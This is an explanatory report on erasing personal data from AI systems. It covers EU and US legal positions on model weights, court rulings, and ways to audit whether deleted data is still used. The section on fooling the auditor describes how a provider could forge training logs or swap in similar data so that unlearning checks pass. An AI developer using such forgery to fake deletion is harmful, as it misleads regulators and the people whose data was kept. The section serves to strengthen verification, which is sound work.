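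Some controllers anonymized data instead of deleting it, but used weak techniques. Many also excluded backups from erasure without giving a reason. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on erasing data from backups, including what "without undue delay" means there. So almost eight years after the GDPR took effect, regulators had not settled how quickly a company must erase data from its backups.

The real situation is probably somewhat worse than these answers suggest. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than a tenth answered. The EDPB suggests that some stayed silent because they had no procedure to describe or feared an investigation. The good practices it praises include using software that automatically records each deletion and tracking the share of requests answered within one or three months, but only the deletion records provide evidence about the data itself.

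### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR clearly applies to an index, a cache or an agent's notes. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant's saved memories usually sit in storage that software can search by person, much like an ordinary customer database. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the GDPR applies to a model's weights.

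#### The Hamburg argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. Its example is the invented sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Before training, software splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", each of which also occurs in other words. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The regulator considers this a fact about language, not information about a person called Mia Müller.

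The paper then compares tokens with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each one points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection finds no such targeted link in tokens or in the numbers that relate them.

Researchers have extracted training data from models, but the paper gives two reasons why this may not matter legally. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and the Court counts a way of identifying someone only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. To confirm that a model is repeating its training data, an attacker needs expertise and access to the training files, which developers rarely publish. One research team spent only about $200 on queries, but the regulator notes that this figure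 excludes the researchers' time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

If the Hamburg regulator is right, a person can demand erasure of what goes into and comes out of an AI system, but not of anything in the model. On its view, training on personal data still has to be lawful, and people keep their rights over the training files, but a company that uses somebody else's unlawfully trained model does nothing unlawful by using it. The Danish regulator holds a similar view, according to the law firm MoFo (2024). The Danish regulator had compared a model to a statistical report, which is no longer personal data once it contains only totals and conclusions.

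The argument from tokens would also imply, wrongly, that a text file doesn't contain the name "Mia Müller", because the file stores it as letters that occur in countless other words. What matters is whether the system can put the pieces back together. According to the paper, no key restores the complete training set from the weights, as a key restores an encrypted file. But Reid wants to know whether the model can produce her phone number, not whether it can reproduce the complete training set.

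The point about effort is stronger, at least for someone who appears once in a huge web crawl, but it is weaker when a company fine-tunes a model on its own files. The supplier has those files, can search them in seconds, and can lawfully query its own model, and Reid can recognize her own number without seeing the files.

#### A test for each model

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information can relate to a person even if software has encoded it in a form that hides the connection, and a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data that someone can later extract.

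A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the chance of a user obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The regulator has to consider every means of getting the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the company has to supply the evidence.

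Some models can't be considered anonymous because of what they are designed to do. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people using its training data. If the supplier fine-tuned its model so that staff could ask about customers' buyers, it would be hard to call that model anonymous.

When a developer has used data unlawfully, people can ask for its deletion, and regulators can order it even if nobody asks. Regulators can also fine the company, limit its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider the risk to people, the cost and technical difficulty, and whether the company could retrain the model instead. Under Article 19 of the GDPR,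 developers may also have to tell the companies that use their model about an erasure. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use.

The opinion sets no deadlines for removing data from a model, but it suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object or ask for erasure first. This is sensible because removing a file before training is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

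"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold either. A rare leak becomes likely over many answers, so a test's result depends on how many questions the tester asks. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers who advise AI companies, write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organizations had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions but were only partway there.

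#### Other answers

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treated the prompt as the key that connects a model's contents with a person in a blog post. Whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. A hospital's tool for summarizing X-ray reports and a public chatbot could run on the same weights, and only the chatbot's operator might have to treat the weights as personal data. This approach fits the GDPR's focus on realistic means of identification, but a developer who publishes weights can't know what prompts others will use.

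Checking is also a burden for companies that use other people's models. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts Hamburg's view with one under which a company must find out, before using a model, whether someone could extract personal data from it and whether its developer trained it lawfully. The law firm expects this to take considerable effort, and many developers don't publish the information needed.

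France's regulator, the CNIL, addressed erasure more directly in guidance it issued in 2025. It uses a test much like the EDPB's to decide whether the GDPR covers a model. If the GDPR applies, the developer should retrain the model without the person's data unless that would be disproportionate. This depends on how sensitive the data is and how harmful its disclosure would be. The developer can batch requests and retrain periodically. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the model's output, preferably with general rules against revealing personal data rather than just a list of the people who complained.

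The CNIL's approach is practical, but it allows an even longer gap between the reply and the removal. Reid could receive a correct answer on time in April, saying that the company will leave her data out of its next model in the autumn. Until then, or permanently if the company doesn't retrain, a filter would only hide her data.

| Position | Does the right to erasure reach the weights? | What the supplier would do about its fine-tuned model |
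|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection | No | Keep the model, but erase Reid's details from training files, prompts and stored answers |
| VISCHER | It depends on the prompts that users are likely to enter | Assess how its own staff use the model |
| EDPB | Yes, unless the supplier shows that the chance of obtaining personal data is insignificant | Produce that evidence, or erase the data |
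| CNIL | Yes, under a similar test | Retrain if proportionate, otherwise filter the answers |

### Complaints against AI companies

The privacy group noyb has asked regulators to decide such questions in individual cases. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would also block everything else about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and the Irish regulator was still working on it in March 2025.

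That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. The story was invented but included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search. noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. Under Hamburg's view, stopping the output would be enough.

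Complaints about training have led to faster results, though not to the removal of data from a model. In June 2024 noyb complained in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users seemed to have no way of removing their data afterwards. Meta paused the plan that month at the Irish regulator's request. It started training in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block the plan.

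The Irish regulator took the social network X to court in August 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using certain European posts it had collected between May and August, and made that commitment permanent in September. The privacy group noyb, which had complained to nine regulators, asked what would happen to data X had already fed into its systems.

### Two copyright rulings about weights

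Courts in Munich and London considered a similar question in November 2025, when copyright owners argued that trained models contained their works.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, large parts of which ChatGPT produced in reply to simple prompts. On 11 November the court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that both this memorization and ChatGPT's answers counted as copying. The lyrics existed in the model only as probabilities spread across its parameters, but the court still considered them copied because a user could make them readable again. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which permits automated analysis of copyrighted works, did not cover memorization. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

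A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had, so this claim failed. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

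The rulings conflict less than they seem to, since both are compatible with the view that some models store some works. GEMA could compare ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics, while in the London case the model had not been shown to contain particular photographs.

Neither court was deciding whether weights are personal data. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while the GDPR protects information about a person, however it is worded. If the supplier's model outputs that Reid wants to leave Harlow, it reveals personal data even if it copies no phrase from the memo. A model that reproduces the lyrics of a song about clouds has copied the author's expression without revealing anything about an identifiable person, except perhaps who wrote them.

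Memorization is also easier to prove for lyrics than for personal details. A model that outputs a long passage of lyrics word for word must have memorized it, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance, but it could produce a correct birth date or job title by chance. The EDPB nevertheless counts personal data inferred from a model even if the data is inaccurate, so a person may have a data protection case where a copyright owner would have none.

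The Munich court's reasoning weakens Hamburg's argument about tokens, because the judges gave little weight to the fact that training breaks text into fragments. A regulator could borrow that reasoning, but it would still have to apply the GDPR's own test of how likely someone is to identify a person.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon change these rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The part on the AI Act is already law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and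 the final negotiations can begin only after that. The existing GDPR applies until those negotiations end.

The member states want a new article that lets companies develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. They would also let training data include small amounts of sensitive data, such as health data, if the company did not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data would have to delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's version also required deletion first, but let a company protect the data instead if deleting it would take disproportionate effort, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

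The law would then explicitly allow companies to hide sensitive data instead of removing it. Because unlearning has limits, they would probably do so often.

Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI*, noyb's statement of 23 October. The group says the new article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards the member states added would apply anyway. On KIberblick's less drastic reading, a company that relies on a legitimate interest must still weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, who keep their right to object. The wording will matter a great deal for erasure because, if training is lawful without consent, a person has no consent to withdraw and can't easily claim that the company processed the data unlawfully. They would usually have to object first, and the company could refuse if it had compelling reasons.

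The member states' negotiating position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had opposed the Commission's narrower definition since February. But they also propose that data with names replaced by codes should not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone from it. A company that uses another developer's model might try to apply this rule to the model's weights. That would be hard to argue if its users could type in a name and get an answer about that person.

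Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Germany objected mostly to other parts of the package.

### Deadlines in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but some American rules set a number of days for the deletion itself.

| Rule | Time allowed | What must happen by then |
|---|---|---|
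| GDPR, Article 12 | One month, or three with an extension | The company replies |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | The company deletes the data |
| California's data broker platform | 45 days after the broker receives the request | The broker deletes the data |
| Federal order against Everalbum (2021) | 90 days | The company destroys its models |
| Federal order against Rite Aid (2023) | 45 days | The company deletes images and the models derived from them |

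#### California

In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that Hamburg's paper had intensified an international debate about personal data in models. A month later, California's governor signed a law that contradicts Hamburg's position. Since January 2025, under the state's privacy act, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

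A Californian can therefore argue that a deletion request covers a model's weights, and the amendment avoids the European debate about what it means to store something. The amendment doesn't specify how a company should delete one person's data from a model. The right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person who asks, and the act excludes much publicly available information. Someone who told a chatbot about an illness therefore has a better claim than someone whose name a crawler found on a public website. A company can also leave data in a backup until it restores or next uses that backup.

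Loomba and Leong note that the act treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. If an assistant infers from a user's questions that they are pregnant and saves that inference for use in a profile, it is personal information even though the user never mentioned being pregnant.

California has a separate system for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since 1 January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. Brokers did not have to start collecting the requests until 1 August 2026, so a request made on the first day could go uncollected for seven months.

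From August, a broker has to check the platform at least every 45 days and then has 45 days to delete, so a new request can take up to 90 days. The broker must also keep deleting new data about the person at least every 45 days, which stops it from buying the same record again. It can be fined $200 per request for each day it is late.

The broker has to pass the request on to its contractors, but it doesn't have to recover data it has already sold. Since 2026 brokers have also had to tell the state whether they sold data to developers of generative AI, or shared it with them, in the past year. That may help regulators trace the data.

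#### Orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further than European regulators in requiring companies to delete models. It does this through settlements with companies it accuses of unfair or deceptive conduct, so a consumer can't demand that a model be deleted.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept them indefinitely. It also used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology. The FTC's 2021 order gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' biometric data.

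The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the software wrongly flagged customers. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and 60 days to tell third parties that had received the material to delete it.

An order to destroy the whole model avoids the technical problem of unlearning, but it removes everything the model learned lawfully. Destruction may be proportionate for a face recognition system built largely on misused photos, but a regulator would find it much harder to justify destroying a general language model over one person's phone number. The FTC also relies on the company to report that it has finished. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm its deletions in writing.

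## How can anyone check that data is no longer used?

Suppose Dana Reid gets a letter saying the supplier has erased her data. She can't test this herself, because only the supplier's staff can use the assistant or open its index. Even they can't be sure from a single test, because every check can raise false alarms and miss data.

| Check | Who can run it, and what they need | How it can raise a false alarm | How it can miss data |
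|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the item | Any user of the system | The model guesses the item or infers it from other records | The question is badly phrased, or a filter blocks the answer |
| Inspect storage | The operator, or an auditor who can read every store | Bytes remain that no query uses | The copy is compressed, reworded, encrypted or somewhere else |
| Compare with a never-exposed control | Anyone who can build a second system | The two systems differ by chance | The tests don't touch the behavior that changed |
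| Plant unique marker text | The data owner, before anyone collects the data | The marker matches by luck, which is very rare | The system never learned the marker, or somebody removed it |
| Membership inference | Anyone who can see the probabilities a model gives to text; strong versions also need many trained models | The model has seen similar text | One item leaves too weak a signal |
| Cryptographic proof | The operator produces it, and others verify it | A software fault spoils the proof of a real deletion | The proof doesn't cover other copies |

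### Why an unanswered question proves little

An assistant may fail to reveal a fact because its search missed a record that still exists. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the disclosures in MemCut, the assistants' accuracy fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, even though the remaining records gave away most of the secrets.

Asking more questions helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose an auditor asks 200 independent questions and the assistant never reveals the discount. If each question has a probability p of revealing it, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)^200. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

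(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The assistant could therefore still reveal the discount in up to about 1.5 percent of answers. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions asked without a leak, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such questions.

The questions also have to be independent. If the auditor uses 20 wordings ten times each, and a cache returns the same answer every time, the auditor has run only 20 tests, and the limit rises to 14 percent. If the scoring program detects only half of all leaks, the limit for 200 questions doubles to about 3 percent. The limit applies only to the kind of question the auditor asked. An assistant that never reveals the discount in reply to direct questions might reveal it every time someone asks for a summary of Harlow's account.

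A correct answer also needs a comparison, because the assistant may have guessed. Saleh and colleagues compared against agents that had never been exposed to the secrets. Those agents produced no secrets in 200 cases, so by the same arithmetic their true rate of lucky guesses was probably below 1.5 percent.

### Estimating the lag from daily checks

Repeated questions can also show how long data stays in use. Suppose a publisher deletes a page and asks an AI search tool about it at the same time every day. If the page's content last appears on day 3 and is missing from day 4 onward, the lag is between three and four days. Daily checks can't distinguish a lag of 10 minutes from one of 20 hours, so it makes sense to check more often on the first day.

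One answer that omits the content does not show that the content is gone. If a tool still holds a page but uses it in only 30 percent of its answers, a single daily question will usually miss it. With nine questions a day, the chance that all of them miss it is about 4 percent (0.7^9). The publisher should also keep checking after the content disappears, because a restored backup can bring it back.

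Some items will still be in use when a study ends, as in the citation test by Liu and colleagues. Leaving such items out makes the typical lag look too short, and so does assuming that they vanished on the last day. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each item for as long as somebody was observing it:

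share still in use = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n₁ is the number of items in use and under observation at the start of the first period, d₁ is the number that vanish during it, and so on for later periods.

In an invented two-week study, a publisher deletes 12 pages on the first day and another eight a week later. Ten of the 20 pages vanish within a week of their deletion, six from the first group and four from the second. The study then ends for the second group. Of the six pages left in the first group, three vanish during their second week. The estimated share still in use two weeks after deletion is

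(1 − 10/20) × (1 − 3/6) = 25 percent

Seven of the 20 pages, or 35 percent, were still in use at the end of the study. That overestimates the share still in use after two weeks, because four of the seven had only one week to drop out of use. The median lag is about a week. The publisher can't calculate an average lag because nobody knows how long the remaining pages will stay in use.

### Inspecting storage and searches

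Inspecting files can reveal data that questions miss, such as the deleted embeddings that Chakraborttii and colleagues found in ChromaDB's files.

An inspector who searches for exact bytes can miss a compressed copy. Chakraborttii and colleagues tried to recover text from embeddings compressed by storing each number at lower precision. On their scale from 0 to 1, recovery fell only from 0.207 with 32 bits per number to 0.193 with eight. With one bit it was 0.123, still above the 0.073 they got from random noise.

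An auditor can also examine what happens during a search. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, deleted 70 percent of the entries in an index of 114,516 embeddings built with the search library FAISS. The library's built-in filter kept every deleted entry out of the results, but FAISS performed exactly as many distance calculations as it did without the filter. When they replayed 100 searches and recorded each step, they found that every search compared the query with at least one deleted embedding.

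People who see only the results can't detect this, as Culatana and Li acknowledge. It doesn't reveal the deleted text, but it can change the answers. When the deletions were concentrated in one region of the index, a search that skipped deleted entries and repaired the links around them found 4 to 42 percentage points more of the correct top ten than FAISS's filter did. The gap grew with the share of entries deleted. When the deletions were random, there was no difference.

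Comparing the index with several clean ones, the step missing from Mukkuzhi and colleagues' tests, would show such effects directly.

### Planting text that nobody could guess

Data owners can get much clearer evidence if they prepare beforehand. For example, the codes that Chen and colleagues put on their test pages showed which version of a page an AI tool had used. For trained models, Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend a ranking test (*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, 2024).

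Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random nine-digit numbers, picks one at random, adds it to an article and keeps the others secret. Later, it measures how well a model predicts each of the 1,000 numbers. If the model never trained on the article, the published number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, if the publisher counts any of the top k places among N numbers as a match,

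chance of a false accusation ≤ k/N

This holds for any model, even if the publisher doesn't know what else the model trained on. However, the publisher needs the probabilities that the model gives to text, which chatbots usually don't show. If another website copied the article, a match may also come from that copy.

Failing to find a publisher's marker number in a model is weak evidence that the article was deleted. The model may not have memorized a number that appeared only once in its training data, or the developer may have removed such numbers while cleaning the data. The publisher therefore has to find the marker in the old model before drawing any conclusion from its absence in the new one. Even then, the developer may have removed only the marker, and the rest of the article may still affect the new model.

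### Membership inference

Without a marker, an auditor can look for subtler signs that a model was trained on an item. Models usually predict their training text a little better than similar text they weren't trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to detect this difference in the first model's predictions.

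The strongest versions involve training many reference models, some with the item and some without it, and comparing the target model with both groups. For example, models trained with the Harlow memo might have an average loss of 2.0 on it, while models trained without it average 2.6. If the supplier's model has a loss of 2.1, it was probably trained on the memo. How probable this is depends on how widely the losses vary within each group.

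Researchers often measure how well a test works by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to a billion parameters. It worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, so given one item of each kind, it would rank them wrongly more than three times in ten. Tests that use less computing because they don't train reference models can do little better than chance.

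A single item leaves little trace in a large model, partly because these models are trained on most of their text only a few times. Newer tests therefore combine the signals from many items, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). These tests are more useful to a newspaper with thousands of articles than to a person named in one memo.

Similar text also causes false alarms. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. If the supplier's model trained on an email that repeats the memo, a test could wrongly indicate that the model trained on the memo itself.

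In their paper on ranking tests, Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate for a commercial model, because that would mean retraining the model without the item. Some researchers instead use text written after the model's training data ended, but a test can then succeed just by detecting newer subjects. Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either, because other people quote the published article, and the model may have trained on those quotations.

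#### When a good score is misleading

Developers often treat an AUC near 0.5 as evidence that unlearning worked. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this with two small language models. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The second version of each model was not fine-tuned on those 200 records, so a sound test should have given an AUC close to 0.5.

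With abstracts of scientific papers, the test scored 0.47 for both models. With books, it scored 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so it could easily distinguish the omitted books from the comparison books and would have wrongly rejected a genuine deletion. The comparison books came from a different source than the omitted books. For one model, Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same source as the omitted books, and the score rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

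A model that unlearning has ruined can also pass the test. In four settings of a method based on gradient ascent, the average AUC was close to 0.5, but the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose 13-fold to 49-million-fold on the records they were supposed to keep. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required a model to change mainly on the deleted records and to keep its general ability. On the scientific abstracts, retraining passed every check in all three runs, while none of the approximate methods did in the settings tested.

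Ordinary maintenance can also look like partial forgetting. When Gulati and Wunder trained a model on new records without deleting anything, its loss on the 200 records still rose. The increase was 13 percent of the increase after real retraining for the abstracts, and 6 percent for the books.

Even an excellent test produces many false alarms when deletions are rare. Suppose an auditor looks for 100 deleted records among 10,000 others, using a test that catches 95 percent of the deleted ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 records correctly and 100 wrongly. Gulati and Wunder estimate that at the same 1-to-100 ratio, only 37 to 79 percent of the records flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted ones, even though both detectors had AUCs above 0.99.

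### Can the weights themselves prove removal?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that an item is gone, because training can produce the same weights with or without it.

Training software averages the gradients of all the items in a batch. Suppose that, for one weight, the memo has a gradient of 4 and another document has a gradient of 2, which average 3. Two different documents with gradients of 1 and 5 also average 3, so they change the weight by the same amount. Matching the averages for billions of weights at once is much harder, but replacing the memo with an exact duplicate would match them all.

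This also weakens training logs as evidence. A log lists the batches and the weights after each step, so an auditor can repeat them. A dishonest provider could keep its old model and, in the log, replace every batch that contains the memo with one that has nearly the same average gradient. The repeated steps wouldn't match the log exactly, but auditors have to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can show only that it followed a suitable procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check the procedure as it runs.

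Later work found such forgeries easier to catch than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary rounding differences and found that forged batches often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets a strict tolerance should notice them. It also describes an earlier reply in which Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor with the original hardware and software should accept no error. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that suitable replacement data is extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, although a dishonest provider would search for it.

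These replies make logs more trustworthy, but they don't make the weights sufficient evidence on their own.

#### Fooling the auditor

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tested two ways for a provider to cheat, using small image classifiers.

In one method, the provider retrains without the deleted images but replaces each one with the most similar remaining image. The log is accurate, so repeating the logged steps reveals no error. The method also passed a check in which data owners plant mislabeled images and later test whether the model still repeats the wrong labels.

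But this cheating may not achieve much. On two of the three image sets, the resulting model classified the deleted images about as well as an honestly retrained model did, so it had apparently kept little extra information about them. Cheating also took slightly longer than honest retraining.

In the other method, which is faster and more clearly dishonest, the provider makes small changes to its original training log instead of retraining. On one set of photographs, the resulting model scored 100 percent on the supposedly deleted images, versus 84 percent after honest retraining. It passed the log check with a tolerance of about 0.001 for most steps, but the mislabeled images exposed it. Suliman and colleagues included this kind of substitution in their tests, and a stricter tolerance should also expose it.

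An auditor can't detect the slower method by setting a stricter tolerance, because that method's log contains no errors. The auditor could instead choose the random order of the training data, so that the provider can't pick convenient substitutes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defenses against both selective sampling and the use of similar items.

### What signed records and proofs certify

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. Chakraborttii and colleagues' encryption method produces a signed fingerprint of the user's identifier, the old and new key numbers, and the time. None of these depend on the contents of the database, so a company could sign the same record without encrypting anything.

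*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that issues a more informative receipt. After a deletion, the system queries each of its stores again and marks the receipt incomplete if any still holds the data. But it doesn't erase backups or copies on other machines, and the receipt doesn't cover them.

A certificate that an entry in a system's memory has no influence on its output can also go out of date. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) studies a type of memory in which an entry that has no influence on the current output can gain some after someone adds another entry, so the certificate is reliable only until the memory changes.

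Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger evidence. They let a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data involved. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the data, so that nobody can swap the data later. With *V3DB* (2026), a company can prove that a search result came from a committed version of its index. The auditor would still need evidence that this version leaves out the memo.

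*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to models that people have personalized on their own devices. The developer publishes a list of weights to set to zero. The device adjusts the remaining weights to preserve its user's personalization, then proves that it followed the prescribed steps. For an image classifier, generating the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory.

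The proof certifies that the new weights are the correct result of those steps. Maheri and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee forgetting, which they test separately. They also state that the old model may still exist on the device. They suggest requiring a proof with each later answer or update, so that the device can't go back to the old model unnoticed.

Anyone can copy ordinary digital data without leaving a trace, so no signature or proof can rule out another copy. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains, a deletion certificate for such data can show at most that somebody deleted one copy.

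Quantum states can't in general be copied, so cryptographers have designed encryption in which the recipient can prove that it gave up the only copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes how a customer with an ordinary computer can use such encryption to upload data to a quantum server. But the guarantee covers only data that the recipient has never decrypted. An AI assistant has to read a memo to answer questions about it, and could then copy the text.

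### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor would first need a list of every location where the provider keeps the data or copies derived from it, with records of where the data came from and when any of it was deleted. A provider could leave a location off the list, by mistake or on purpose, so the auditor should compare the list with other evidence, such as cloud storage bills and backup schedules.

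To test answers, the auditor needs accounts that the provider can't tell from ordinary users' accounts. Otherwise, the provider could filter only the auditor's questions. The auditor should see the raw output and know when an answer came from a cache. To inspect storage, the auditor needs access to the files themselves, including backups.

For a trained model, the auditor needs predictions from the versions before and after the deletion, a list of the training data, and some retrained models for comparison. The auditor may not need the weights. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, comparing the two versions' losses on each record worked about as well as a method that also used gradients, and took 0.067 seconds per record instead of 0.108. Such a comparison can expose what people asked to delete, so the provider should run the old version for the auditor rather than hand it over.

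The auditor also has to start before the deletion, because markers have to be in the data when the provider collects it and the auditor has to confirm that the system can reproduce them. Later visits should be unannounced, and some should take place after the provider restores a backup or releases a new model, when deleted data is most likely to return.
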